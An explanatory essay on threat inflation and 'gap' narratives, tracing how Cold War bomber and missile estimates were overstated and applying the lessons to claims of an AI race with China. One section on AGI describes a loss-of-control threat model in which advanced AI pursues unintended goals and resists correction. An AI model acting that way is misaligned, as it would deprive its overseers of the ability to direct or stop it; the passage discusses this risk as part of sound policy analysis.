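# Threat inflation and "gap" warnings about rival AI progress

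## What threat inflation is and how intelligence estimates go wrong

Threat inflation is the presentation of a threat as larger or more urgent than an impartial reading of the evidence would support. In the 1950s, American officials warned that the Soviet Union was overtaking the United States, first in bombers and then in missiles, but neither gap existed. A gap narrative is a public story that a rival has pulled ahead in some decisive capability or soon will. Current gap narratives mostly concern China and artificial intelligence, a field in which the United States still leads. A false warning wastes money, and it might also produce the race that officials feared, because a country that builds up its capabilities to counter a lead its rival does not have may give that rival a reason to seek one.

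The political scientists Thrall and Cramer, who edited a volume on the subject after the invasion of Iraq, define threat inflation as an effort by elites to create concern beyond "the scope and urgency that disinterested analysis would justify". The word "effort" suggests intent, but threat inflation doesn't require lying. *Alarums and Excursions*, a Cato Institute chapter on why American leaders exaggerate danger, gives the example of a novice on the gentle slopes of New Hampshire who hears tales of avalanches in the Canadian Rockies. The warning may be entirely true, but it leaves out how likely an avalanche is. Politicians who come of age among exaggerated warnings may also believe them, so sincerity does not distinguish threat inflation from honest error.

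A warning can be mistaken without being threat inflation, as long as it doesn't go beyond the available evidence. Albert Einstein, Leo Szilard and other scientists pressed for an American atomic bomb because they feared a German one, but Hitler decided against a crash program in June 1942. *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, is generally hostile to such programs, but it concedes that the scientists were right to push ahead in 1942, given how little they could know.

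The political scientist Kaufmann (2004), in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, turns this into a test. A claim counts as inflated, as opposed to ordinarily cautious, if it meets any of four conditions:

1. It goes beyond the range that disinterested experts would find plausible.
2. It belongs to a run of worst-case assertions about matters that have little logical connection with one another.
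3. Its proponents apply a double standard to intelligence, which favors the most alarming reading.
4. It is circular. The Bush administration cited Saddam Hussein's hostile intentions as evidence that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, and cited the weapons as evidence of the intentions.

A run of worst-case estimates is probably the easiest sign to use, because people can spot it before anyone knows the truth. Honest errors on unrelated questions should fall on both sides of the truth, but errors on related questions can all fall on the same side. An analyst who overestimates a factory's floor space will also overestimate its output and the force it equips, so the three errors count as one mistake. Appealing to disinterested experts is less reliable. Few people outside government can afford to watch foreign missile sites, as the Cato Institute chapter points out, so most of what anyone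 knows about a threat comes from the government or from analysts with ties to it.

In theory, public debate should weed out inflated claims, because voters pay for wars and weapons and so have reason to scrutinize the case for them. Scholars call this the marketplace of ideas. Kaufmann explains why it failed in the debate over Iraq in 2002–03. The administration reframed the issue from containing a regional aggressor to preventing an attack on American soil. It controlled the intelligence and released the parts that supported its case. The presidency had more authority than outside critics, whatever the quality of their evidence, and the press, independent experts and the opposition party failed to counter that advantage. The shock of September 11 also made the public less skeptical. Kaufmann thinks that all of these factors except the shock are part of the structure of American politics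 and could produce the same failure again. His diagnosis is open to dispute, and Krebs and Kaufmann offer competing explanations of the debate in *Selling the Market Short?* (2005).

### How agencies make an estimate

An intelligence estimate covers a rival's capabilities, meaning what it has or could have by some date, and its intentions, meaning what it plans to do. A satellite can photograph a bomber but cannot show a decision that foreign leaders have not yet made. Policymakers mostly want to know about the future, so analysts have to extrapolate from evidence about the present. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates* quotes a participant in the process who insists that estimates are considered judgments and "not predictions of the future".

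The most formal intelligence product is the National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), the joint written judgment of the agencies in the US intelligence community. According to the Belfer Center's *National Intelligence Estimates*, senior officials or congressional leaders typically request one. An intelligence officer circulates a paper that sets the key questions, and analysts from several agencies write a draft. After an internal critique, agency representatives review the text line by line and assign a level of confidence to each key judgment.

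Confidence is easy to confuse with likelihood. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) sets rules for all the intelligence agencies in *Analytic Standards* (2015), which ties words of likelihood to numbers: "unlikely" means 20 to 45 percent, "likely" 55 to 80, and "almost certain" 95 to 99. Confidence describes how good the evidence and reasoning are. An analyst might think it likely that a rival will field a new missile within five years but have low confidence in that judgment because it rests on a single source. The rules bar analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. But a paper from the National Intelligence University (NIU) criticizes the standards for not defining the confidence levels, which analysts have used inconsistently.

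An agency that disagrees with an intelligence estimate can record its dissent. A declassified CIA description of Cold War practice mentions "the usual footnote of dissent". The intelligence chiefs of the army, navy and air force also had this right, although they sat on the supervising board only as observers. Anyone checking who misjudged a threat has to read these footnotes, because a dissenting agency may have been right when the estimate was wrong.

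In a speech, an official can quote an estimate's alarming number and drop the range, the confidence level and the dissent, or ignore the estimate altogether. In October 2002 the intelligence agencies judged that Saddam Hussein was unlikely to start an unprovoked attack with weapons of mass destruction, but Kaufmann shows that senior officials continued to argue as though he could not be deterred.

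Even a sound estimate covers only one side, so it cannot establish that a gap exists or which side it favors. That requires a net assessment, which compares both sides' forces or capabilities. For example, the 1961 figure of four Soviet intercontinental missiles, cited in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article, is an estimate. Comparing it with the American total of about forty is a net assessment, and it shows a gap in the United States' favor.

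### Four routes to overstatement

When analysts have little data, their estimates depend more on assumptions. Suppose an analyst counts ten new weapons this year. If production grows by half each year, the annual figure after five years is about 76; if it doubles each year, the figure is 320. Both estimates rest on the same evidence and differ only in the assumed growth rate. ODNI therefore requires analysts to state any assumption that bridges a key gap in the evidence and to explain what follows if it is wrong. The problem is worse for AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that AI cannot be counted as easily as planes and missiles, and that existing measures of its capabilities are imprecise.

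Analysts can also fill the same gaps by mirror imaging, which Heuer (1999) describes as assuming that the other side will act as the United States would in its place. His book, *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, collects articles first written for CIA analysts. If Americans would build a weapon as fast as their factories allowed, they may conclude that the rival is doing so. In Heuer's own examples, however, analysts underestimated the chance of a nuclear test. In 1977 many analysts tended to dismiss signs of a South African nuclear test site because they could see no enemy on whom Pretoria could use a bomb. In 1998 they expected fear of American sanctions to keep India from testing, but India tested. Finding mirror imaging in an estimate therefore does not by itself show whether the estimate is too high or too low.

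Officials are also punished more for missing a real threat than for raising a false alarm. An official who misses a threat can expect an inquiry, but one whose predicted threat never arrives can say that the warning worked. Some of the resulting bias toward warning is rational. If missing a threat is nine times as bad as a false alarm, warning makes sense whenever the threat's probability *p* is above one in ten (9*p* > 1 − *p*), and most warnings near that threshold will turn out false. This ordinary caution becomes inflation when the speaker presents the one-in-ten chance as the expected outcome. Hindsight adds to the pressure to warn, because critics who know the outcome understate how ambiguous the evidence was, as CIA's *Why Bad Things Happen* observes.

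Politicization is the bending of intelligence, or of its public use, to suit a policy, a budget or a campaign. In SMU's *Joshua Rovner on Iraq and the Politics of Intelligence*, an interview about his book on the subject, the political scientist says it happens when policymakers press intelligence chiefs to support their position, or when analysts slant their findings to match their own views. The typical symptom is unrealistic confidence, since a hedged estimate is of no use in a political argument. On Iraq, Rovner thinks pressure from the administration helped spoil the intelligence itself, whereas Kaufmann blames officials who picked the assessments they liked. The difference matters for later cases because better analysis would not stop officials from quoting selectively.

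### The security dilemma, spirals and deterrence

Overstating a threat wastes money, and it can do further harm depending on how the rival reacts. Because no higher authority enforces bargains between states, many of the steps that make one state safer make others less safe. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) defines this as the security dilemma. Before the First World War, Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but that navy also put Germany's colonies and trade at risk, whatever Britain intended.

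Jervis explains the logic with a stag hunt. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they catch a stag and eat well. If one leaves to chase a rabbit, the others get nothing. Everyone prefers the stag to a rabbit and a rabbit to nothing, so nobody wants to leave, but anyone who expects another hunter to leave had better go first. A hunter who voices this suspicion makes matters worse, because the others then expect that hunter to leave and become likelier to leave themselves, which makes leaving the sensible choice. A gap narrative spreads the same kind of suspicion on a national scale.

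Fear of waiting while a rival goes ahead drives the dilemma most strongly, and people can disagree about how bad that outcome would be. Opponents of a crash program for the hydrogen bomb thought the United States could survive a Soviet lead, while advocates thought such a lead would almost certainly bring catastrophe. Fear can also make people overlook the best outcome. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memorandum about railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. It compares a British line alone, a Russian line alone and both together, and recommends building, but never mentions that neither side might build.

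Two accounts of how wars begin differ on whether alarm or complacency makes a rival more dangerous, so they lead to opposite advice. Both go back to Jervis's *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), and an MIT course handout, *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, compares them. In the spiral model, a state threatens or punishes its rival, expecting this to improve the rival's behavior. The rival, frightened or angry, becomes more hostile, and the first state decides that it was too mild and does more of the same. In the deterrence model, a state makes concessions with the same expectation. The rival concludes that threats work, asks for more, and does not believe the first state when it finally means to stand firm.

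The handout also lists conditions that favor firmness or conciliation. Firmness is safest against a state that knows it is the aggressor, because such a state sees any concession as weakness. A state that sincerely believes it is the injured party, even wrongly, may respond better to conciliation. Concessions are riskier when they increase the rival's power to take more.

A rival's behavior will rarely show whether the spiral model or the deterrence model applies, because the same hostile act can come from fear or from ambition. Jervis (2001) remarks in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?* that if behavior did show this, governments would presumably recognize the dilemma and try to cope with it. The best evidence is in private records, which would favor the spiral model if they showed that leaders feared falling behind, regarded their own buildup as defensive and welcomed ways to stabilize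 the rivalry. Evidence that leaders took restraint for weakness, or held back only where they expected resistance, would favor the deterrence model.

The Cold War includes examples of both. Stalin approved North Korea's attack on the South in 1950 only because he was convinced the United States would not resist, and Jervis finds that Stalin showed restraint mainly where he expected a strong Western response. But Jervis attributes the American and Soviet nuclear buildups after the mid-1960s to "nightmares of inferiority" rather than hopes for gain. Jervis also describes an intermediate case, the deep security dilemma, in which both sides might settle for safety but each feels safe only with the larger army, so no amount of reassurance is enough.

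The archives are closed while a rivalry is still in progress. An observer can still ask whether the rival's program began before or after the warnings about it, and whether the rival has shown restraint when the other side did. Neither answer is conclusive, and trying restraint to find out is dangerous if the rival turns out to be an aggressor.

### AGI, loss of control and slowing agreements

The supposed finish line in AI is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as capable humans. Superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans across nearly all fields, might follow soon after. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race toward it risks defeat and war, as earlier arms races did, and also loss of control, a new danger in which humans can no longer direct or stop advanced AI systems. This could happen without the systems hating anyone,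 if they pursued goals their makers did not intend and resisted correction. Building AGI is faster without regard for safety, so a government or company that fears coming second has a reason to neglect precautions.

One proposed way out is a slowing agreement, in which rival states slow or limit AI development for safety. As in Jervis's stag hunt, each side might prefer that both slow down but fears slowing down alone. Verification would reduce that fear by letting each side check on the other. But states would have to accept the monitoring, and Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms eventually to put superintelligence within reach of widely accessible hardware.

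They also doubt that China is racing for superintelligence now, but warn that it may feel compelled to start if the belief that there is a race spreads. This prediction comes from the spiral model and fails if Beijing has its own reasons to race. The opposite mistake would also be harmful, because a country that slowed down after underestimating its rival would be holding back alone.

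## The bomber gap, 1954–1957

In 1953 an American military attaché saw a large new jet bomber at Ramenskoye airfield, south of Moscow. The Soviet Union displayed it at the May Day parade in 1954, and NATO named it the Bison. It looked equal to the B-52, a long-range bomber the United States was just starting to produce. Soviet scientists had already surprised American experts twice. They exploded an atomic bomb in 1949, nearly three years sooner than the experts had predicted, and a hydrogen bomb in August 1953, nine months after the first American test.

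The early forecast was modest. CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, a history of American intelligence on Soviet strategic forces, cites a 1954 National Intelligence Estimate that projected about 100 jet heavy bombers by mid-1959. This was nearly accurate, because Soviet factories built fewer than 100 Bison bombers in all. The large errors came over the next three years, when analysts had seen more of the aircraft.

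### From ten bombers to seven hundred

On Aviation Day in July 1955, ten Bisons flew past the reviewing stand in Moscow, then circled back and flew past again in different formations. They were probably the only Bisons in existence, but there seemed to be at least 20. Because some of any air force's planes are always out of service, analysts assumed there were up to 40 in total. The Bear, a propeller-driven heavy bomber, also made its first appearance that day, in a group of three.

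The NIE of March 1956, which the CIA history reprints, estimated that the Soviet Union had about 40 Bisons and 35 Bears in January of that year. It projected 400 Bisons and 300 Bears in service by mid-1959. The table shows how the forecasts changed. The last two rows include tankers.

| Date of estimate | Heavy bombers expected in 1959 | Heavy bombers expected in 1960 |
|---|---|---|
| 1954 | about 100 (jets only) | – |
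| March 1956 | 700 | – |
| January 1957 | – | 800 |
| November 1957 | 250–450 | 400–600 |
| December 1958 | 100–150 | 100–200 |

To reach the March 1956 figures, Soviet factories had to build about 700 Bisons and 460 Bears by mid-1959, or around 16 and 10 a month. The flypast contributed little to that total directly. Even if it had led analysts to double their count, so that the true force in January 1956 was about 37 aircraft rather than 75, correcting the count alone would lower the 1959 forecast only from 700 to about 660. If the December 1958 estimate was right, the true figure was 100 to 150, so more than nine-tenths of the error would have come from overestimating future production.

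A false count of Bisons could also have led analysts to overestimate the production rate, but it would not explain why the forecast for the Bear, which had not been flown in circles, was too high as well. The agencies had projected about 90 Bisons and 130 Bears in service by mid-1957. In May of that year, CIA's *Desirability of Interim Revision of Estimate on Soviet Heavy Bomber Strength* (1957) put the actual numbers at 35 to 45 Bisons and 30 to 40 Bears.

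Assumptions about how quickly workers learn can make high production rates look attainable. Aircraft workers get faster with practice, and a common rule of thumb is that each doubling of total output cuts the labor per aircraft by a fifth. At that rate, the hundredth bomber takes less than a quarter of the labor of the first, so the same workforce can build more than four times as many a month. This calculation only shows how many bombers a factory could build, and actual production depends on how many the government orders.

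### The force that Moscow was supposed to want

The analysts knew very little about Soviet orders, and in March 1956 they admitted that they could not estimate the planned size of the bomber force with satisfactory confidence. They assumed that the Soviet Union would keep its existing long-range units and replace their old aircraft. In January 1956 those units had 1,145 bombers, of which 760 were Bulls, piston-engined copies of the American B-29. The analysts assumed that all the Bulls would be retired and the units brought closer to full strength, and arrived at 1,400 bombers for mid-1959. Half would be Badgers, jet medium bombers that could reach most American targets only on one-way missions, and the other half would be Bisons and Bears.

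Analysts included heavy bombers in their estimates because they reasoned that Soviet leaders would consider it essential to be able to attack American nuclear forces, would have to rely mainly on aircraft to do so, and would therefore put substantial effort into long-range bombers. The CIA history shows that this reasoning closely followed American experience. The United States had moved from the B-29 to the much larger B-36 and then to the B-52, and analysts expected the Soviet Union to do the same.

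This was mirror imaging. The Soviet air force had traditionally supported armies in the field, and after the war it seemed more interested in striking targets in Europe and Asia than in North America. By May 1957 Soviet factories were producing Badger medium bombers so fast that CIA estimators thought the medium bomber force might soon be considerably larger than forecast. The agencies may have underestimated medium bombers while greatly overestimating heavy bombers.

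Mirror imaging only partly explains the overestimate. The March 1956 estimate correctly judged that Soviet leaders wanted to be able to hit the United States, but it expected them to rely on bombers. By the late 1950s they had decided to use missiles instead, a possibility the estimate had listed among its reasons for caution.

The agencies nearly diagnosed the problem themselves. In the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Deception* (1957), they considered whether a Soviet hoax had inflated their figures. They thought this unlikely, partly because the Soviet Union had passed up easy ways to push the estimate higher, but they could not rule out "self-deception". They explained that the forecast of 800 bombers for mid-1960 depended on "general principles" about what the Soviets required, so an error in the current count would affect it only slightly.

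### Who wanted the higher number

Senator Stuart Symington, a Democrat and former Air Force secretary, was warning about Soviet air power before the Aviation Day flypast. In June 1955, according to the newspaper report *Comparisons of Air Power*, he argued that the United States led in only one class of air power and the Soviet Union in at least two. He wanted more money for supersonic fighters.

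On April 16, 1956, six weeks after the agencies forecast 700 bombers, Symington opened hearings on American airpower. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Symington Subcommittee's Airpower Findings* (1957) says the hearings were meant to determine whether the Air Force had adequate policies, legal authority and money for its missions. Allen Dulles, the director of central intelligence, was due to brief the senators two days later. The text prepared for him, CIA's *Communist Bloc Air Capabilities Through Mid-1959* (1956), covered the same period as the March estimate.

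General Curtis LeMay, who commanded the American nuclear bomber force, said that within a few years Russia would have twice as many Bisons as the United States had B-52s and would gain strategic air supremacy. Defense Secretary Charles Wilson disagreed, as the New Zealand newspaper Press reported in *U.S. Air Force Budget* (1956). He pointed out that the B-52 could fly much higher and farther, and that the Russians had no tankers to refuel the Bison in flight. Bisons could therefore reach only a limited number of American targets unless their crews flew one-way missions.

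The March estimate supported Wilson on refueling, since it found no evidence that the Soviet Union had moved beyond experiments. It also cautioned that the projected Soviet force for 1959 could not be predicted "with confidence." LeMay turned this uncertain forecast into a prediction of Soviet supremacy, and his prediction meets Kaufmann's test for threat inflation better than the estimate does.

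The Air Force had the most to gain. It had received $2.5 billion less than it recommended for 1957 and wanted nearly 50 percent more for 1958, according to the press clipping *Twining Due for New Questioning*. It also claimed there were almost 100 Bisons, when the agencies together had estimated about 40. The Democrats gained an argument against President Eisenhower in an election year.

The other services argued for lower figures. The Army's intelligence chief refused to endorse the January 1957 forecast of 800 bombers. When the agencies lowered the forecast that November, the Army and the Joint Staff still thought it too high, and the Navy accepted only the bottom of the range. They were right, but they too had a stake in the forecast, because they competed with the Air Force for money. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Bombers and Aircraft Carriers* traces to Symington's inquiry a dispute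 over whether carriers could do part of the bombers' job. Two Republican members, Leverett Saltonstall and James Duff, had widened the inquiry to include naval aviation. Saltonstall later rejected the majority's conclusions in *Dissenting View of Symington Airpower Report* (1957), and Duff agreed.

CIA had less at stake in the outcome, but it had little authority over the question. Bird and Bird explain in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* that government directives assigned military intelligence to the armed services and limited CIA to economic and scientific work. Factory output counted as economics, so CIA analysts could assess the bomber force by studying how many planes Soviet plants were delivering. In April 1957 three CIA offices, including the one for economic research, reported that the number of bombers in service was well below the forecast.

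Their evidence about the factories was poor. CIA's *Estimated Floorspace of Moscow/Fili Airframe Plant No. 23* (1957) used German aerial photographs from September 1942 to measure the roofs of the plant that made the Bison, then added upper floors and new buildings from prisoners' reports and photographs taken from the ground. It estimated about 2.8 million square feet of floor space, including about 190,000 for final assembly. But the analysts did not know how the assembly hall was laid out or what the new buildings were for, and they could not work out from floor space alone how many bombers the plant was making.

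### What the U-2 changed

The U-2, an American spy plane that could fly higher than Soviet fighters, first flew over the Soviet Union in July 1956. Accounts conflict on how its photographs affected fears of a bomber gap. In one version, a pilot photographed about 30 Bison bombers at a single airfield, and analysts multiplied that figure by the number of Soviet bomber bases, which produced the bomber gap. In another, the photographs ended the scare.

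The agencies had forecast 700 bombers in March, before any U-2 had crossed the Soviet Union, so the U-2 did not create the gap. Its photographs also provided no bomber count to extrapolate from. CIA's *The End of the Bomber Gap*, an extract from the agency's history of the U-2, reports that the July flights covered nine long-range bomber bases and found no Bisons at any of them. Dulles later called the pictures "million-dollar" photography. They helped the White House turn down Air Force requests for extra B-52s to "catch up" with the Soviets.

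But the same history goes too far in claiming that the photographs settled the controversy over Soviet bomber strength. The agencies had identified about 25 home bases for the long-range force, so Bisons could have been at a base the U-2 had not photographed. Pictures of airfields also could not show what Soviet factories would build by 1960. The U-2 helped to correct the count of existing aircraft, but most of the error was in the forecast, and in January 1957, six months after the flights, the agencies were still forecasting 800 heavy bombers.

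Secrecy also limited the effect of the photographs. When the CIA began issuing lower Bison figures in November 1956, it could not reveal where they came from. Some members of Congress suspected that the old figures had been used to win money for the Air Force, or that the White House had ordered the new ones to hold down spending. Many CIA analysts had no access to the photographs either, which may be why those studying the Bison plant in October 1957 were still measuring its roofs from wartime German photographs.

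The agencies eventually lowered their forecast because Soviet bomber production kept falling short of it. In May 1957 CIA estimators acknowledged that production had "again lagged behind our estimates" and questioned the figure of 800. But they advised against correcting it immediately, because they wanted several more months of evidence and doubted that they should revise such a contentious number separately from the other military forecasts. The figure stood until November, when the agencies cut it to 400–600.

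The larger cut came in December 1958. John Eisenhower, the president's son and a White House aide, compared the two estimates in *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*. The agencies now believed that the Soviet Union had probably decided, within the past year or so, not to build up its existing heavy bombers rapidly. A CIA document of August 1962 puts the force at about 170 to 200 aircraft. The Air Force accepted that figure but still expected a new supersonic heavy bomber to enter service from 1964.

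### How many American bombers the scare produced

The United States eventually built more than 2,000 B-47 medium bombers and almost 750 B-52s. The timing makes it implausible that the whole fleet was a response to the bomber gap, although some accounts treat it as one. The B-47, which made up nearly three-quarters of the total, was in service by 1953, before the Soviet Union had shown the Bison in public, and the B-52 was already going into production.

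The scare may still have enlarged or sped up existing programs. After the 1956 hearings, Congress gave the Air Force more money than the administration had requested, but the White House refused some of the extra B-52s sought in response to the supposed gap. The false forecast probably affected the size and pace of the B-52 program more than the decision to have a large jet bomber force.

The alarm had one useful result, the U-2 spy plane. In March 1954 President Eisenhower told his science advisers about the Bison and his fear of a surprise attack. They set up a study of the country's defenses, and its intelligence panel pushed for the design that became the plane.

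There is little sign of an arms-race spiral in bombers. The Soviet Union did not match the American force, and in 1962 it had about a quarter of the heavy bombers the agencies had forecast for 1960. It had put its resources into missiles, so the danger of a Soviet nuclear attack on the United States was still growing while the bomber threat shrank.

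## The missile gap, 1957–1961

On August 26, 1957, the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. Nobody had a defense against such a weapon. On October 4, a rocket of the same type put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit. American intelligence agencies were about to cut their forecast of how many bombers the Soviet Union would have, and the missile seemed to explain why Moscow had built so few.

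A month later a committee of outside experts gave President Eisenhower the secret Gaither report. Eisenhower had wanted a second opinion on matters such as early warning, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*. The committee went further and called for an urgent expansion of American missile forces and much higher military spending, though it also favored new efforts to negotiate arms limits. It relied on Air Force figures that projected a Soviet force of hundreds of ICBMs or more. Eisenhower set aside most of the report, but its conclusions leaked to the press.

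In December 1957, U.S. intelligence agencies issued a special National Intelligence Estimate, CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957). They expected the Soviet Union to have up to 10 prototype ICBMs ready between mid-1958 and mid-1959, 100 about a year later, and 500 two or at most three years after the first ten. They had previously expected the first ten in 1960 or 1961, according to a briefing dated the following day, CIA's *Soviet ICBM and Other Ballistic Missiles* (1957).

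The figure of 500 Soviet ICBMs had a weak basis. Fred Kaplan, in a chapter that Bird and Bird reprint, argues that Air Force intelligence had expected 500 long-range bombers and changed "bombers" to "ICBMs" when the bombers failed to appear. In the estimate itself, however, the agencies wrote that they had "arbitrarily" defined a substantial force as 500 missiles and then worked out how soon the Soviet Union could have one. Both accounts may be true, since the agencies could have taken their arbitrary number from the earlier bomber forecast. But because they also wrote that the Soviet Union would seek a substantial force as rapidly as possible, the illustrative figure became a forecast.

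### The forecasts and the actual force

The table gives the forecasts for mid-1961 and mid-1963. The 1957 figure is for missiles and the others are for launchers, which limit how many missiles a country can fire at once. Most of the figures come from the estimates themselves. The CIA director's figure of 150 comes from *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), and the actual numbers, which CIA analysts worked out later, come from Bird and Bird.

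| Estimate | Whose view | Mid-1961 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIE 11-10-57, December 1957 | all agencies | up to 500 | – |
| NIE 11-8-59, February 1960 | joint range | 140–200 | 350–450 |
| | Air Force | 185 | 640 |
| | Army and Navy | about 140 | – |
| NIE 11-8-60, August 1960 | CIA director | 150 | 400 |
| | Air Force | 200 | 700 |
| | Army and Navy | 50 | 200 |
| NIE 11-8-61, June 1961 | joint range | 50–100 | 150–300 |
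| | Air Force | at least 120 | 550 |
| | Army and Navy | "a few" | 100–200 |
| NIE 11-8/1-61, September 1961 | joint range | 10–25 (in September) | 75–125 |
| | Air Force | about 50 | about 250 |
| Actual launchers | | 4 | 91 |

Even the lowest forecast in 1960, the Army and Navy's 50 launchers in mid-1961, was twelve times the true number. Anyone who treated the dissents as the limits of the plausible range would have ruled out the correct figure. Kaplan dates the two services' forecast of 50 to as early as February 1960, but that month's estimate lists their forecast as about 140. They lowered it to 50 after six more months in which nobody found a launch site.

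### Why the error lasted

American analysts used radar and intercepted signals to count test flights of the Soviet missile and estimate its range, accuracy and warhead. But their evidence on production and deployment was "fragmentary and equivocal," as Sherman Kent, who headed the board that drafted the estimates, wrote in February 1961. Kent would have preferred not to estimate how many missiles the Soviets would deploy, but thought the threat too important to leave the numbers out. CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970) includes his unpublished note and a post-mortem by the estimator Howard Stoertz.

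The small number of Soviet test flights was an early sign that the forecast was wrong. By the summer of 1958 CIA had counted six ICBM tests. Thomas Lanphier, who worked for Convair, the maker of the American Atlas ICBM, thought six was far too few for a country about to field 100 missiles, because Convair expected to test a missile at least twenty times before calling it ready. He concluded that CIA had missed most of the tests. Senator Stuart Symington, for whom Lanphier had once worked, took the complaint to the CIA director, Allen Dulles, and then to Eisenhower. A committee looked for the missing tests and found none. Lanphier was right that the count contradicted the forecast, but the error was in the forecast, which CIA took several more months to accept.

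A panel of missile experts had expected 30 to 40 Soviet tests by July 1959, but there had been only 25 when it met that August. The panel decided that the program was moving at a "deliberate" pace, and the agencies stopped believing it was a crash program. The panel still thought the Soviet Union could have 400 to 500 missiles by late 1962, because the tests were continuing and the panel saw no sign of a replacement.

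The missile in those tests, which Americans called the SS-6, worked well but made a poor weapon. It weighed about 500,000 pounds, depended on railways and massive launch pads, and used a fuel that crews could not leave in its tanks for long. The agencies later estimated that Soviet leaders decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few and develop a smaller successor. American analysts had projected long production runs for both the SS-6 and the Bison bomber, but Soviet leaders chose not to build many of either.

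Photographs could have exposed the overestimate of Soviet missiles sooner if they had covered more territory. Eisenhower stopped U-2 flights over the Soviet Union for sixteen months at the height of the controversy, partly because of Soviet protests and hopes for arms control. The flights ended for good when the Soviet Union shot down a U-2 on May 1, 1960. In *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Howard Stoertz* (American Archive of Public Broadcasting, 1986), Stoertz recalls that the plane could not search enough territory to establish the size of a missile program.

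Failure to find missile sites is strong evidence of their absence only if the search covers enough ground. A force of 140 launchers would have needed about 17 sites at eight launchers per site, which the agencies later took to be typical. If these sites were scattered at random and photographs covered a tenth of the likely area, the chance of missing every one would be about 17 percent. If the photographs covered half the area, it would be less than one in 100,000. In April 1960 an interagency group finished checking about 95 suspected locations and could confirm only the test range at Tyuratam, in Kazakhstan. The Army's intelligence chief gave this result more weight than his colleagues did. In a footnote to the August 1960 estimate, the Office of the Historian's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid–1965*, he warned that dismissing such negative evidence led to "unrealistic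 over-estimation".

By February 1960 the agencies had also switched from estimating how many missiles the Soviet Union could build to estimating how many it would build. This was an improvement in principle, because misjudging Soviet plans had caused most of the bomber error, but they knew even less about Soviet plans than about Soviet factories. *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, published by the Office of the Historian, calculated that Moscow would need 400 to 500 missiles on launchers in mid-1961 to be very confident of crippling American bomber bases and unprotected missile sites. The agencies did not think Moscow would pay for a force that size, and projected 140 to 200 instead. The low figure was based on one missile factory and the high figure on two.

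This was another case of mirror imaging, since the analysts based the Soviet requirement on the targets an American planner would want to destroy. According to The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* (2022), Soviet leaders judged about 200 ICBMs a sufficient deterrent, partly because their economy was weak. By August 1960 the agencies admitted that their calculations varied too much with the assumptions to be a reliable guide.

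Khrushchev tried to make the high figures believable. He boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and in February 1959 he announced that mass production of ICBMs had begun. A CIA paper that June presented the claim as fact. According to the Arms Control Association, when his son asked about the boasts, Khrushchev said that the number of missiles mattered less than whether Americans believed in Soviet power. He claimed mass production more than a year after the forecast of 500 was made, so the claim could have helped sustain that forecast but not prompted it.

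The Air Force again had the most to gain from a high estimate of Soviet missiles, and its reasoning was partly circular. In February 1960 its intelligence chief argued that Soviet leaders could see what ICBMs made possible and must therefore be seeking "decisive military superiority". In September 1961 the Air Force cited Moscow's aggressive foreign policy as evidence that the Soviets already had a large ICBM force. Such circular reasoning is one of Kaufmann's four signs of threat inflation. Officers at Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bomber force, claimed that the Soviets were hiding missiles in barn silos and medieval monasteries, so photographs that showed no missiles could not count as evidence against the claim.

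The CIA's estimates of Soviet missiles were also far too high, even though the agency was not buying missiles itself, so the armed services' interest in buying them does not explain the whole error. Estimators tended to hedge toward the worst case, as CIA's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* describes, and no one asked whether policy should prepare for the most likely threat or the most dangerous one.

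Some outsiders tried to allow for error but started from the wrong number. Analysts at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked mainly for the Air Force, tested their conclusions by assuming 150 or 250 Soviet missiles instead of 500, which they thought was a generous allowance. The CIA had stopped sending the estimates to contractors after 1958, and RAND did not know that some agencies expected only 50.

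### How satellites and a spy corrected it

On August 18, 1960, the United States launched the first fully successful satellite in a secret program called Corona. It returned more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights combined. The photographs were not very sharp, but analysts needed to show that missiles were absent from a very large area, so coverage mattered more than detail. Over the following year, the satellites showed that many suspected launch sites were something else and that the real ones were still under construction.

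Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence, contacted the CIA and the British in August 1960. In the spring of 1961 he told them that the missile gap was a hoax and that Khrushchev had almost no ICBMs, though he warned that the Soviet Union would have many in time. The CIA did not change its estimate on his word alone, but his report fitted what analysts were learning from the test range. An explosion there in October 1960 had killed the commander of the Soviet missile forces, and analysts gradually worked out that a new ICBM had blown up during its first test. If a replacement was so close, Moscow had less reason to deploy the old missile widely.

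The agencies were still slow to lower their estimates. As late as June 1961, they forecast 50 to 100 launchers for the middle of that year. *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (Office of the Historian, 1961) cut the figure to 10–25 in September, after satellites had photographed the first new sites. Daniel Ellsberg, a RAND analyst who advised the government, later remembered this estimate as giving exactly four missiles, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists repeats his figure. Four was the actual number of launchers in mid-1961, but the agencies did not yet know that.

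The intelligence agencies forecast 75–125 Soviet launchers for mid-1963, and the true number was 91. Photographs of sites under construction made the number easier to predict, since even the simpler sites had taken at least two years to build, and the agencies thought experience might cut that only to about 18 months. The Air Force, which relied less on the photographs, forecast 250.

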